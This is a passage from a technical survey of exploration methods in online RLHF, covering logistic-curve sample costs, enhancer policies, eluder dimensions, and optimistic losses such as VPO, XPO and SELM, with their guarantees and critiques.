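Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, reduced the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning. When a standard algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, their procedure compares that trajectory repeatedly with a fixed baseline trajectory and converts the win rate into a reward difference. It skips the new comparisons if past ones already determine that difference well enough. The conversion inverts the logistic curve, which takes many more comparisons where the curve is flat. The standard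 algorithm only has to tolerate small errors in the rewards. For general preferences, where no reward exists, they reduced the problem to finding an equilibrium of a game.

### The flat ends of the logistic curve

Dividing a small error in a win rate by the slope of the curve gives the resulting error in the reward gap. The slope is p(1 − p), where p is the better response's chance of winning. It is largest when the two responses are evenly matched and falls roughly exponentially as the gap grows. After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

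| Reward gap | Better response wins | Inverse slope | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 | 509 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

At a gap of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. A thousand comparisons will probably include no such win, whether the gap is 10 or 12.

The ellipsoid magnifies the problem. Its radius c is proportional to the inverse slope, so the number of comparisons needed to offset it grows with the square of the inverse slope. The ellipsoid also applies the worst slope to every pair, including evenly matched ones. Papers that restrict rewards to lie between 0 and 1, as Wu and colleagues do in their work on greedy sampling, keep the inverse slope below 5.1 and can treat it as a constant. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling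 in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, object that this range is too narrow for questions with a single correct answer, where one response should beat another almost every time. They report that all earlier bounds for online RLHF grow exponentially with R_max, the largest possible reward gap.

The number of comparisons needed depends partly on which responses people compare. Chen and colleagues criticise algorithms that draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Suppose the reference response has a reward of 0 and two candidates have rewards of 5 and 6. The candidates beat the reference response 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and each must be compared with it roughly 2,000 times before the difference between these rates reaches twice its standard error. If people compare the candidates directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about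 15 comparisons give the same precision.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent in stages. In each stage, one response comes from the policy in training and the other from a fixed opponent, which is the reference policy in the first stage. The policy is trained to achieve a high win rate against this opponent, with an optimistic bonus on the win rate instead of the reward. At the end of the stage, the trained policy becomes the next opponent. Even a weak opponent allows some progress, because a policy that beats it nearly every time must be better by at least a constant amount. After about R_max stages, the opponent is good enough that any shortfall in reward is at most 20 R_max times the shortfall in win rate.

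The resulting number of comparisons is of order d R_max⁷ / ε², up to logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in R_max, but ignoring constants, it improves on a factor of exp(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21. With a reward gap that large, the better response wins with odds of more than a billion to one. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features and that the KL penalty becomes very weak as the number of rounds grows. Its value therefore lies mostly in showing that exponential dependence on R_max is avoidable.

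Chen and colleagues tested how the choice of opponent affects training by running repeated rounds of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model in place of human labellers. After three rounds, drawing both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 91% against the starting model, while drawing one from the starting model gave 89%. The average reward scores differed much more, at −0.02 and −2.63 respectively. (The printed table reverses these scores, which contradicts both the text and the paper's main results.) A policy can thus beat a weak opponent about 90% of the time and still have a lot of room to improve. A simplified version of the full algorithm, which left out part of the bonus, made less difference on held-out prompts, with a win rate of 73.3% compared with 72.4% for repeated DPO.

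In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) remove the exponential from the main term of the regret bound in a different way. A successful dueling learner increasingly compares the best arms with each other, and the slope for two equal arms is always 1/4. In the linear case, their regret is of order 2d√T + κd³, up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the largest inverse slope. The first term matches the rate for numeric rewards, so they conclude that comparisons can be as statistically efficient as direct rewards.

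For large gaps, that conclusion applies only to extremely long runs. With ten features and gaps of up to 10, the second term is larger until T reaches about a trillion, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With gaps of up to 1, it is larger for about the first 65,000 rounds. But in simulations with 30 arms and 2,000 rounds, their algorithm had lower regret than most of its competitors, so the bound may well overstate how much early mistakes add to regret.

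### Widths for general reward functions

The ellipsoid requires rewards that are linear in known features. For other classes of reward function, Ben Yahmed and colleagues keep every function whose log-loss on the past comparisons is within a set margin of the best fit's. The width of a pair is the largest difference between the reward gaps that any two of these functions give it. This is Russo and Van Roy's approach with gaps in place of rewards and log-loss in place of squared error.

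Wu, Shi and colleagues use a measure that relates disagreement about a new pair to disagreement about the old ones. For two reward functions r and r′, let

D(x, y₁, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂)].

The pairwise uncertainty U(x, y₁, y₂) is the largest value, over all r and r′ in the class, of

|D(x, y₁, y₂)| / √( λ + Σ D(xᵢ, first response, second response)² ),

where the sum runs over past comparisons. Any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels in D. Suppose that a class contains two functions which agree about A and B but differ by 1 in the reward they give C, and that λ is 1. After 100 comparisons of A with B, D is still zero on all the data, so the uncertainty for A against C is 1. Nine comparisons of A with C reduce it to 1/√10, or 0.32. For linear rewards and a suitable λ, U is at most √(zᵀV⁻¹z), the unscaled width from before.

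Wu, Shi and colleagues turn U into a bonus by multiplying it by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, then capping the result at 1. They also define the eluder dimension differently from Russo and Van Roy, as the largest total that any sequence of comparisons can produce when each round contributes the smaller of 1 and U². This dimension stays small if a few comparisons settle most of the disagreements among the candidate functions.

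Ben Yahmed and colleagues adapt the eluder dimension to the logistic curve. They cite a proof that, for generalised linear models, a dimension that treats all functions in the class alike must grow with the inverse slope. Their version measures errors relative to the true reward function and weights them by the slope at the true gap. Errors in the flat part of the curve, which have little effect on people's choices, therefore count for little.

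The general preference model has no rewards to recover, so Wu and colleagues replace D with the difference between two candidate win probabilities for the same pair. People's choices are direct samples of the win probability, so the learner doesn't need to invert a logistic curve or use a baseline to fix a reward level. With either model, finding U means searching over pairs of functions for the largest disagreement, and Wu, Shi and colleagues warn that repeating this search in every round can take too much computation in practice.

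## Exploration bonuses in online preference learning

An online learner can use the width of a pair to decide which comparisons to collect next. It needs new comparisons because coverage is often poor. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the 7-billion- and 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma model. This means the two models' probabilities for the same response typically differ by a factor of around e^456. They argue that with gaps this large, a fixed data set is unlikely to cover the best policy.

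### The loop with a bonus

A computed bonus adds one step to the usual online loop. After fitting a reward r̂ to the comparisons so far, the learner computes a bonus b(x, y) for each response from that response's width. It then takes the Gibbs policy for r̂ + b, proportional to π_ref × exp(η(r̂ + b)), draws two responses, asks a person to choose between them, and repeats.

In the algorithm of Wu, Shi and colleagues, the first response comes from the new policy and the second from the previous round's policy.

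The bonus is in the exponent, so it multiplies a response's odds by e^(ηb) if the other responses have no bonus. In the earlier example with three responses, a learner that underestimated C's reward by 0.5 gave C a probability of only 0.9% at η = 10. If C alone has a bonus, its probability rises to 56% with a bonus of 0.5 and to 99.5% with a bonus of 1. C then appears in many comparisons, its estimate rises and its bonus shrinks. At η = 1, even a bonus of 1 raises C's probability from 1.0% to just 2.6%, because the KL penalty limits exploration as it does any other change to the policy.

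### A second policy that explores

Xiong and colleagues apply optimism to a second policy rather than the main one. The main policy is the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward, with no bonus. The second policy, called the "enhancer", supplies the other response in each pair, and the learner chooses it to maximize its uncertainty relative to the main policy.

A short calculation shows why this is enough. Let π₁ be the main policy, π_r the best policy, and φ(π) the average feature vector of a policy's responses. For linear rewards,

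J(π_r) − J(π₁) = (θ* − θ̂)ᵀ(φ(π_r) − φ(π₁)) − (1/η) × KL(π_r ‖ π₁).

The ellipsoid from the previous section limits the first term to c√(zᵀV⁻¹z), where z = φ(π_r) − φ(π₁). The main policy's loss is therefore at most the width of its pair with the best policy. The learner can't choose to collect comparisons for that pair, because it doesn't know the best policy. But if it always picks the opponent whose pair with the main policy has the largest width, the best policy's pair can't be wider, and the new comparisons reduce the width of the chosen pair.

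The same equation limits the search for an opponent. The loss is never negative, so (1/η) × KL(π_r ‖ π₁) is also at most the width. Xiong and colleagues restrict the enhancer to policies that meet this condition, which include the best policy with high probability. In their interpretation, the information from a comparison must justify moving away from the main policy. In the example at η = 10, the enhancer may write C every time if the gap between C and the other responses is uncertain by at least 0.48. At η = 1, an uncertainty of 1 lets it raise C's probability only to just under 5%.

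Their guarantee requires about d rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, with d/(γ²ε²) comparisons in each, where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve. The total is of order d²/(γ²ε²). At least one of the main policies is then within ε of the best, and the learner uses a validation set to pick it. Few rounds with many comparisons suit language models because each round requires retraining.

When a diverse data set already exists, Xiong and colleagues use the reference policy as the opponent and don't compute widths. The guarantee then depends on how well the existing data cover the difference between the best policy and the reference policy. They consider a large initial data set realistic, citing Meta's Llama 2 project, which started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more.

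A bonus in the main policy's reward pushes that policy towards poorly measured responses, so its users see exploratory responses. With an enhancer, the main policy is always the learner's best current guess, and developers can train it with ordinary PPO or DPO. But the guarantee covers only the main policy. If users see both responses, a poor enhancer also gives them worse responses, although the KL condition reduces this harm as the widths shrink.

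### Extending the enhancer to general preferences

Ye and colleagues apply the same design to the general preference model, which does not assume a hidden reward. One reason to drop this assumption is accuracy. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise model, which reads both responses together, from the same Llama 3 model and data. The pairwise model was right on 94.8% of the reasoning questions in a standard test, compared with 87.8% for the reward model. In the other categories, the two were within two percentage points of each other.

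Without rewards, a policy's score depends on its opponent. Ye and colleagues define the score as the policy's chance of winning, minus its own KL penalty, plus the opponent's. At the Nash equilibrium, both policies score one half. A policy's loss is how far its score falls below one half against the opponent against which it scores lowest.

In each round, the learner fits win probabilities to the comparisons and takes the equilibrium policy for them as its main policy. It also chooses a second policy, the enhancer, for which the candidate win probabilities disagree most about the outcome against the main policy, relative to their disagreement on past data. Choosing the enhancer this way matters more than it does with rewards, because the main policy's loss depends on whichever opponent would exploit it best. The learner cannot identify that opponent, but it is no more uncertain about how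 the main policy would do against that opponent than against the enhancer.

The number of rounds T is the smallest number that is at least twice the eluder dimension d of the class of win probabilities. With N candidate functions, each round uses

18 T log(2TN/δ) / ε²

comparisons, so the total is of order d² log(N)/ε². The reason for the factor of two is that the squared widths add up to at most d over all rounds. After 2d rounds, at least one round must have had a squared width of one half or less, and in that round the main policy's loss is at most ε.

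With d = 10, a million candidate functions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 20 rounds of about 740,000 comparisons each, or nearly 15 million in total. This is a worst-case bound with loose constants, so it isn't an estimate of how many comparisons training a real model would take.

### Why squared errors replace errors

Both guarantees need on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, as in ordinary bandits without a KL penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, show why. The earlier proofs drop the negative KL term from the loss and are left with a sum of widths. Keeping track of the penalty gives a regret of order

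η × d × log(NT/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the eluder dimension and N is the number of candidate rewards. Regret now grows with the logarithm of T instead of its square root.

The improvement comes from the shape of the objective. Suppose that the learner takes the Gibbs policy π_f for some reward f, while the true reward is r. Solving the Gibbs formula for r and substituting it into the objective shows that, for a single prompt, the loss is exactly

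J(π_r) − J(π_f) = (1/η) × KL(π_f ‖ π_r).

Now let e = f − r be the error, and move gradually from the true reward to the learner's by using the reward r + se, with s rising from 0 to 1. Let π_s be the Gibbs policy at each point, and write E_s and Var_s for averages and variances over its responses. The loss at that point is

L(s) = s E_s[e] − (1/η) log(Z_s / Z_0).

As s increases, the policy shifts towards responses with larger errors, and E_s[e] grows at the rate η Var_s(e). The second term of L(s) falls at the rate E_s[e]. When we differentiate L(s), the two terms in E_s[e] cancel, which leaves

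L′(s) = η s Var_s(e).

The loss starts at zero, so by the mean value theorem the final loss L(1) equals this rate at some s between 0 and 1. A variance is at most the mean square, and therefore

J(π_r) − J(π_f) ≤ η × E_s[(f − r)²].

Zhao and colleagues obtain the bound from derivatives with respect to each response's reward, which amounts to the same calculation.

In the example at η = 10, overestimating C's reward by 0.1 lowers the value by 0.0101. Errors of 0.05 and 0.025 lower it by 0.0029 and 0.0007, so each halving of the error cuts the loss to roughly a quarter. This happens because a small error moves the Gibbs policy only slightly, and the objective is flat around its maximum. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on one response, and a small error can make it switch to another.

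Squaring also makes the total loss grow more slowly. If a width shrinks like 1/√n, the widths over a million rounds add up to about 2,000, while their squares add up to about 14.

### What optimism does in the proof

The bound above measures the error under π_s, a policy somewhere between the best one and the learner's, but the learner never draws responses from π_s. The learner's widths shrink only for responses that π_f produces, so it needs a bound on the error under π_f.

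Optimism provides this. As s increases, E_s[e²] changes at the rate η Cov_s(e², e), where Cov_s is the covariance under π_s. If f is at least as high as r for every response, all errors are zero or positive, and a larger error always has a larger square. The covariance then can't be negative, so the mean squared error is largest at s = 1, where π_s is the learner's own policy:

J(π_r) − J(π_f) ≤ η × (average of (f − r)² over responses from π_f).

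A learner that overestimates a response's reward writes that response more often, so it collects more data on the response it misjudged. If it underestimates the reward, it writes the response less often and collects less of this data. For example, when the learner estimates C's reward as 0.5 instead of 1.0 at η = 10, it loses 0.078 in value. But it almost never writes C, so η times the squared error under its own policy is only 0.022, and the last inequality fails.

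Zhao and colleagues also invoke optimism earlier in the proof, when they replace the variance with the mean square. That step holds without optimism, because the term they drop is a square and cannot be negative. Only moving the error to the learner's own policy requires the overestimate.

With high probability, the fitted reward is within b of the true reward everywhere, so adding the bonus b overestimates the true reward by between 0 and 2b. The regret in each round is then at most 4η times the average of b² under the policy that draws the response. Each b² is a squared width times 16 log(NT/δ), and the squared widths sum to at most d by the definition of the eluder dimension, so the total regret is at most about 64 η d log(NT/δ). For linear rewards, d itself grows with the logarithm of T, which adds a second logarithm to the bound.

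How soon the new bound improves on the older one depends on η. The older argument still applies to the same algorithm, and with these constants it limits regret to about 8√(dT log(NT/δ)). With d = 10, N = 1,000,000 candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, the new bound becomes smaller after about 17,000 rounds at η = 1 and after about two million at η = 10. When η is large, the penalty is weak and the problem is close to an ordinary bandit, so the square-root rate describes it better for many more rounds.

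The regret bound implies a sample complexity of order η d log(N)/ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about ten times as many samples, compared with a hundred times as many at a 1/ε² rate. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* had already reached a 1/ε rate in 2024, but only under a strong coverage assumption that Zhao and colleagues do not need. They also extend their bound to decisions with H steps, which adds a factor of H². If each token of a 100-token response counted as a step, that factor would be 10,000.

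### From numeric rewards to comparisons

Zhao and colleagues prove their theorem for numeric feedback, where the learner sees each response's reward plus noise. They chose this setting because recent reasoning training often scores an answer as right or wrong. They state that techniques from dueling bandits extend the results to comparisons, but they don't carry out the extension.

Wu, Shi and colleagues do so for the Bradley-Terry model and a family of penalties that includes KL. The squared-error argument needs little change, because the constant that comparisons leave unknown doesn't affect the variance of the error. The learner only has to overestimate each response's reward relative to the average reward of the current policy's responses, which is the baseline in their bonus.

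This also explains why the second response comes from the previous round's policy. The learner calculated the new policy's bonus relative to the old policy's responses, so the widths in the regret bound are those of pairs with one response from each policy. Sampling such pairs shrinks those widths.

The resulting regret has the same order as with numeric rewards. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which avoids the flat ends of the logistic curve. The table gives the number of samples needed for a loss of ε, leaving out constants and logarithms of d, T and 1/ε.

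| Work | Feedback | Where optimism enters | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Comparisons, Bradley-Terry | Second policy | d² / (γ²ε²) |
| Ye and colleagues | Comparisons, general preferences | Second policy | d² log N / ε² |
| Zhao and colleagues | Numeric rewards | Main policy's reward | η d log N / ε |
| Wu, Shi and colleagues | Comparisons, Bradley-Terry | Main policy's reward | η d log N / ε |

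In the first row, d is the number of features, and in the others, it is the eluder dimension of the relevant class. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* gives algorithms with a bonus for both preference models. Wu and colleagues had earlier proved a logarithmic bound for greedy sampling without a bonus.

### Computing the widths for a large model

A width has no closed form for a neural network, so the learner would have to search over pairs of networks for each response it considers, and repeat the search whenever new comparisons arrive. An enhancer also requires a search over policies, each of which is a language model. Some researchers avoid these searches by building optimism into the training loss. Others keep the enhancer but replace its search with simpler ways of producing a different second response.

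Xiong and colleagues describe several ways developers have already produced a second policy. For Claude, Anthropic compared responses from versions of the model saved at different points in training, and the Llama 2 project also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. In best-of-n sampling, the main policy writes n responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The second policy then stays close to the main one, because the KL divergence between them is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 for four samples.

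Best-of-n sampling also makes the two responses differ more in quality. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four samples scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above a single new sample. The average gap between the best and worst of the four is twice as large, at 2.06.

However, a high estimated reward does not always mean that the estimate is uncertain. When the learner underestimates C at η = 10, four samples from the main policy include C only 3.4% of the time. Even when they do, the reward model scores C no higher than A and below B, so best-of-n sampling does not select C, although a true enhancer would seek it out. A more accurate judge would pick C whenever it appeared, but would not increase how often the main policy samples it.

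General preferences provide no score to rank by, so Ye and colleagues choose the best response with a tournament. Four responses need three matches, while comparing every pair would take six. If preferences contain a cycle, the winner can depend on the order of the matches.

They tested this on Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, using 60,000 training prompts and a preference model in place of human labellers. In each of three rounds, they refitted the learned preferences to all the data and retrained the main policy from the starting model. The final model beat the best model trained on a fixed data set in 78% of comparisons, as judged by the same preference model that supplied the labels. On AlpacaEval 2, a separate set of prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, its win rate against GPT-4 was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the fixed-data model.

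Xiong and colleagues also used a reward model with 13 billion parameters in place of people. They report that their iterative methods clearly outperformed DPO, and that a model trained from Zephyr-SFT reached 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2.

The results of Ye and colleagues are good evidence that collecting new comparisons during training helps, but weaker evidence that the enhancer does, because all their baselines were trained on fixed data. An online run that drew both responses from the main policy would have shown how much of the gain came from using the enhancer for the second response.

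## Exploration bonuses written into the training loss

In May 2024, three groups found ways to explore optimistically without searching for widths or enhancers. They changed the loss that fits the reward so that the learner matches past comparisons while favouring rewards under which some policy could do very well. The methods are value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), from *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024); exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), from *Exploratory Preference Optimization*; and SELM, from *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024).

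### Favouring rewards with a high best value

For a candidate reward r, let J*(r) be the highest value that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. The Gibbs policy reaches it, and substituting that policy into the objective gives

J*(r) = (1/η) × average over prompts of log Z(x).

The optimistic learner then chooses the reward that minimises

log-loss of r on the comparisons − α J*(r),

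where α sets the strength of the optimism. Cen and colleagues trace this kind of biased fitting to a 1982 method by Kumar and Becker for controlling Markov chains.

When the data are comparisons, adding 5 to every reward leaves the log-loss unchanged but raises J* by 5, so the learner could lower its total loss without limit and learn nothing. VPO therefore requires rewards to average zero over responses from a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. Any reward function can be shifted to meet this condition, so it rules out no policy.

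The three-response example at η = 10 shows how the bonus works. Suppose the learner knows the rewards of A and B (0.5 and 0.6) but is unsure whether C's is 0.5 or 1.0. With the reference policy as π_cal, J* is 0.005 if C's reward is 0.5 and 0.083 if it is 1.0. If nobody has compared C with anything, both values fit the data equally well, and the bonus leads the learner to pick 1.0 because it gives the higher J*.

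Now suppose that people compare C with A ten times and each wins five. Moving C's reward from 0.5 to 1.0 adds 0.31 to the log-loss and 0.077 to J*, so the learner chooses 1.0 over 0.5 only if α is above 4. After 100 evenly split comparisons, α would have to be above 40. The bonus has less effect as evidence accumulates, much as an explicit confidence width would shrink, although the learner never computes one.

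### From the reward to the policy

As in DPO, the learner can skip the reward model and train the policy directly. Rearranging the Gibbs formula gives, for every response y,

(1/η) log Z(x) = r(x, y) − (1/η) log[π_r(y given x)/π_ref(y given x)].

The left side is the same for all responses to a prompt, so we can average the right side over responses from any policy. If we choose π_cal, the average reward is zero, which leaves

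J*(r) = −(1/η) × average over π_cal of log(π_r/π_ref).

Putting this into the objective and rewriting the log-loss as in DPO gives VPO's online loss:

DPO loss + (α/η) × average over π_cal of log(π/π_ref).

The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the calibration policy often generates. Probabilities sum to one, so other responses must become more likely, and the DPO part of the loss determines which of them can do so while remaining consistent with the preference data.

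XPO uses almost the same term. It adds α × Σ log π(ỹᵢ) to the DPO loss, where ỹᵢ is the reference policy's response in round i. This amounts to VPO with π_cal = π_ref, since log π_ref doesn't depend on the policy being trained. SELM arrives at this form by subtracting the reference policy's average reward from the value it maximises.

VPO draws both responses in each pair from the current policy, while XPO draws one from the current policy and one from the reference policy. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* warns that drawing both from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring when η is large, even if the reference policy has good coverage.

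### What the guarantees require

For linear rewards, Cen and colleagues prove that VPO's online regret is at most of order

e^(2B + ηB) × √(κdT),

where B limits the length of the reward weights, d is the number of features and κ is the largest ratio of π_cal to π_ref. The square-root growth matches ordinary bandits, but the first factor is large when regularisation is weak. With B = 1, it is about 20 at η = 1 and 163,000 at η = 10.

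XPO's guarantee has no such exponential in η. Leaving out polynomial factors in the reward range, the number of comparisons is of order

e^(4R_max) × C_cov × log(number of policies) / ε².

The coverability coefficient, C_cov, measures how well the best possible data distribution could cover every policy in the class, whereas ordinary coverage uses the data the learner actually has. In the example, a policy that always writes C is 100 times as likely to write it as the reference policy is. A uniform distribution over the three responses would reduce this ratio to 3, so C_cov is at most 3. The guarantee still has the exponential dependence on R_max that Chen and colleagues criticised.

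Both guarantees assume that the learner finds the best solution to its training problem. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* notes that the optimistic term makes this problem non-convex, and its authors expect the search to get harder as η grows. The difficulty appears even in the three-response example. If each response has its own reward parameter, raising the reward of y slightly changes the calibrated J* at the rate

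π_r(y given x) − π_cal(y given x).

When the reward estimate for C is 0.5, the Gibbs policy generates C 0.87% of the time, compared with 1% for the reference policy. The rate is therefore negative, and a small training step on the bonus lowers the estimate, even though J* is far higher when the estimate is 1.0. As a result, gradient descent can fail to produce the exploration that the theorem guarantees.

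### Why the sign changes for fixed data

VPO's offline loss subtracts the calibration term instead of adding it:

DPO loss − (α/η) × average over π_cal of log(π/π_ref).

With fixed data, overestimates are the main danger, so the learner adds αJ*(r) to the log-loss, which favours modest rewards. Cen and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the policy that maximises

the minimum over r of [J(r, π) + (1/α) × log-loss of r],

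where J(r, π) is the value of π if r is the true reward. Each policy thus gets the score it would have under an unfavourable reward that still fits the data fairly well. This is pessimism, again without an explicit width.

In the example, suppose the data determine the rewards of A and B but contain nothing about C. The penalty is smallest when the rate above is zero, which happens when C's probability equals its calibration probability. With π_cal = π_ref, the learner therefore leaves C at 1%, instead of the 56% that an overestimate of 1.0 would produce. Because the penalty measures pessimism relative to the calibration policy, it doesn't drive the probabilities of unmeasured responses to zero.

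If π_cal is the reference policy, the extra term in the offline loss is a second KL penalty, with the two policies in reverse order from the usual one. If the calibration responses are the preferred responses in the data, the loss resembles DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO that stops preferred responses from becoming less likely.

Cen and colleagues tested the offline version on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with two Llama 2 chat models and Flan-T5-XL. They paired each question's correct answer with each of its wrong answers. DPO's accuracy fell substantially after about 1,000 training iterations, while VPO's held steady.

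### Does the bonus cancel?

Li and colleagues argue that the bonus achieves nothing under the usual KL penalty. They state in a lemma that fitting the reward with or without −αJ*(r) leads to the same set of optimal policies.

The proof has two steps. The first replaces J*(r) by its exact value, which for one prompt is

(1/η) log Σ π_ref(y given x) × e^(ηr(x, y)),

with the sum over all responses. The second rewrites the reward as (1/η) log(π/π_ref), as DPO does. The exponential then becomes π/π_ref, and the bonus becomes

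(1/η) log Σ π_ref × (π/π_ref) = (1/η) log Σ π = (1/η) log 1 = 0.

The bonus is zero for every policy, so only the DPO loss remains.

The algebra is correct, but the second step drops the term (1/η) log Z(x) from the reward. The term doesn't matter in the DPO loss, but here it is the quantity that the bonus is meant to reward. Dropping it shifts each candidate reward so that its best value is zero, which makes the bonus the same for every candidate.

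The lemma therefore depends on how one fixes the level of the rewards. If the level is free, the objective has no minimum, as the example of adding 5 showed. If every reward must have a best value of zero, the bonus has no effect. If rewards must average zero under π_cal, the bonus varies between policies, as in the example where it varied between 0.005 and 0.083.

The losses that VPO, XPO and SELM actually use all contain a term that varies with the policy, so the lemma doesn't apply to them. Li and colleagues concede in an appendix that these losses work in practice, and attribute this to "adaptations and approximations". But the derivations of VPO and SELM subtract an average reward because the reward's level is unknown, and without this subtraction the bonus is not well defined.

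Li and colleagues raise a narrower objection to VPO that does hold. VPO's implementation uses rejected responses in place of samples from π_cal. The proof of its regret bound assumes a fixed calibration policy, but rejected responses change as the policy changes, so the bound does not cover the implementation.

### Other divergences

Li and colleagues extend their argument to objectives with a different penalty for leaving the reference policy. After the same substitution, the bonus takes these forms, up to constants:

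| Penalty | Resulting bonus | Where the bonus is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Usual KL | Constant | Same for every policy |
| Forward KL (policies in the opposite order) | Average over π_ref of log(π/π_ref) | π = π_ref |
| Hellinger distance | Average over π_ref of √(π/π_ref) | π = π_ref |

In the last two rows, the supposed exploration bonus pulls the policy back towards the reference. The forward-KL bonus is the term VPO uses offline, with π_cal = π_ref, to make the learner pessimistic.

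To prove the general version, Li and colleagues write the penalty as an average of f(π/π_ref) over reference responses, for some convex function f. The bonus is then an average of h(π/π_ref), where h(u) = u f′(u) − f(u). At an optimum, the slope h′(u) = u f″(u) must be the same for every response. If this slope always rises or always falls with u, the ratio π/π_ref must be the same for every response too, and it must equal 1 because probabilities sum to one.

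This argument locates the point where the bonus is level but doesn't prove that the point is a maximum. It is a maximum when the slope falls as u increases, as it does for forward KL and the Hellinger distance. Li and colleagues also include Pearson's χ² divergence, where f(u) = (u − 1)² and the slope rises. The bonus is then the average of u² − 1, which is smallest when π = π_ref, so the bonus pushes the policy away from the reference.

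Calibration also removes the bias towards the reference policy under the other penalties. If rewards average zero under π_ref, the reference policy has a value of zero, because its average reward and its penalty are both zero. J*(r) is therefore at least zero, and it equals zero only if the reference policy is optimal, so a bonus for high J*(r) favours rewards whose optimal policy differs from the reference.

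Li and colleagues propose a replacement, the general exploratory bonus (GEB). They define a bonus as optimistic if its gradient raises a response's probability more strongly the less often past policies generated that response. In practice, they use the reference policy in place of the past policies. Bonuses that average −π, 1/π or arctanh(1 − π) over responses from the reference policy satisfy this condition under the usual KL penalty. The terms in XPO and SELM fit the same framework, with −log π as the bonus. To avoid making preferred responses less likely, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected ones.

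This condition uses rarity under the reference policy as a proxy for uncertainty. A response that the reference policy rarely generates still counts as unexplored after appearing in a thousand comparisons, and only the DPO part of the loss depends on those comparisons.

### Pairs that leave the important gap unmeasured

A bonus that pushes the policy towards uncertain responses can still fail if the learner then collects the wrong comparisons. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) prove this for all three methods.

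Their example for VPO has three responses. The best has a reward of 1 and the other two have rewards of 0. The reference policy is uniform, but the calibration policy writes the best response more than half the time. If the first pair leaves out the best response, the learner knows nothing about how the other two compare with it. The optimistic fit then gives the best response the lowest possible reward and at least one of the others the highest, r_max. The next policy almost never writes the best response, so both responses in each new pair come from the other two. Those comparisons measure the gap between the two inferior responses, but the uncertainty that drives the bonus is about their gap to the best one.

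With probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least 0.5 in every round after the first, up to round e^(η r_max)/2. For r_max = 1 and η = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan cite values of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT's KL coefficient, which correspond to an η of 50 to 100. With r_max still at 1, the bound is then more than 10^21 rounds. The example requires a calibration policy that differs from the reference, so it doesn't apply to VPO with π_cal = π_ref.

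Drawing the second response from the reference policy, as in XPO, avoids this problem but can create another. In the second example, the reference policy nearly always writes a response with a reward of 0. Two rare responses, each with probability 1/κ, have rewards of r_max and r_max − 2. When r_max is large, the common response is the kind of weak opponent Chen and colleagues warned about. Both rare responses beat it almost every time, so the comparisons don't show which of them is better.

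Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the learner loses at least 0.01 in every round from the second until round κ or e^(r_max)/2, whichever comes first. The loss can be much larger than 0.01. With r_max = 10, κ = 10,000 and η = 1, a learner in this position treats the two rare responses as equally good and loses 0.38 per round for up to 10,000 rounds. This is consistent with the exponential dependence on R_max in XPO's own guarantee.

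The remedy is to update the calibration policy every round. The learner sets π_cal to its latest policy, fits an optimistic reward relative to that policy, and takes the Gibbs policy for that reward as its new policy. It then compares a response from the new policy with one from the previous policy. The comparison now measures the same gap whose uncertainty the bonus reflects, and the policy supplying the second response improves along with the learner. Wu, Shi and colleagues use the same pairing with an explicit bonus. XPO's theory also allows the second response to come from a mixture of past policies, although its main algorithm uses the reference policy.

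Li and Yan's regret bound grows like T raised to the power (1 + η)/(1 + 2η), with no exponential factor in r_max or η. The power is 0.52 at η = 10 and 0.67 at η = 1, so the bound grows faster at smaller η, where regularisation is stronger. They conjecture that some faster growth of this kind is unavoidable if the exponential factors are removed. The logarithmic bounds of Zhao and colleagues and of Wu, Shi and colleagues are consistent with this conjecture because they assume rewards between 0 and 1, where an exponential in the reward range is only a constant.

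The new bound applies to a much simpler setting than language models, a bandit with no prompts and no shared features. It also grows polynomially with the number of responses, which makes it far too large to be useful for text.

### Gains over passive DPO

The first experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now small and old, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores. The natural baseline is iterative DPO, which repeats the online loop and explores only through the policy's randomness. The XPO paper proves that such passive exploration can need exponentially many rounds when η is large. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

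| Experiment | Loss | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues, Zephyr-7B-SFT | DPO | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 |
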